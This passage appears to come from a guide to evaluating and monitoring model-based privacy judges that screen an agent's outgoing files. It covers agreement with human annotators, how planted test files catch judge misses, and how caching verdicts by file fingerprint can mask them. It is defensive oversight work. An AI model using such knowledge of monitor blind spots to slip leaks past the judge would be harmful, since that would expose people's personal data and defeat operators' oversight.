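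Human reviewers make mistakes too. Tamber and colleagues carefully labeled leaks in 60 messages, then measured how well other labels agreed with theirs. The majority label from paid annotators had a kappa of 0.62. Four model judges averaged 0.45 on their own and 0.54 when they also received the annotators' comments on a different answer to the same task. With those comments, GPT-5.5 reached 0.67, higher than the annotators. The sample is too small for a ranking, and the messages were text, but the results suggest that an operator should measure human reviewers' performance before treating human review as the safe alternative.

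The judges' average rose to 0.59 when they received the annotators' comments on the message they were judging, partly because the comments gave them an answer. An operator who puts labelled examples in the judge's instruction therefore needs to keep the test files and their twins out of those examples.

Agreement between two models can't replace human labels, because models can share a mistaken idea of what is private. In a separate test, the annotators' comments raised the average kappa between pairs of model judges from 0.47 to 0.71, higher than the judges' average agreement with the researchers' labels in any of the three conditions. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that their 13 models tended to rate texts as more private than people did, so two models could easily agree on a false block.

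### Checking the judge in use

A test before release covers one version of the judge and one mix of files, and both will change. Reviewing held files shows the false alarms, but finding misses requires reviewing allowed files, where they are rare. In the example with a 1% base rate, judge A allows 9,410 of 10,000 files, and only 5 of those expose someone. A reviewer who checked 500 allowed files at random would have about a 24% chance of finding at least one of the 5, and would need to check about 4,200 for a 95% chance.

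The reviewer can find more misses by checking more of the files where they are likely, such as those with small type, those bound for public sites, and those where a text detector found lines that the judge left out. The reviewer should also keep checking a smaller random sample, because the targeted one can't reveal a kind of miss that nobody expected.

Planted files give a faster warning. Each week, software could take 20 new files that expose personal data and send them through the same route as an agent's files, to a destination that the gateway treats as public but never delivers to. This tests the whole system, including the conversion and resizing steps. The files must be new each time because a gateway that stores verdicts by file fingerprint would otherwise return the old verdict without running the model.

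One miss in a week doesn't necessarily mean that anything has changed. If a judge with a 1% miss rate is tested on 20 files each week, it will miss at least one in about 18% of weeks. It will miss two or more in only 1.7% of weeks, so two misses are a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the miss rate rose to 10%, this rule would catch the change within a week 61% of the time.

The operator should rerun the full set whenever the model, the instruction, the image settings or the conversion software changes. Wang, Tang and colleagues describe their June results as snapshots of particular model versions and warn that live reruns may give different results as the providers' models change. If a provider offers a fixed version, the operator should use it and test the next version before switching.

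Two versions of a judge can have the same total miss rate but miss different files, so comparing only the totals can hide a problem. A new version might catch six files that the old one missed and miss six that the old one caught. If all six new misses are ticket numbers, the company has lost a protection it relied on. Running the old version twice shows how many verdicts change by chance, and a person can then examine the remaining differences file by file.
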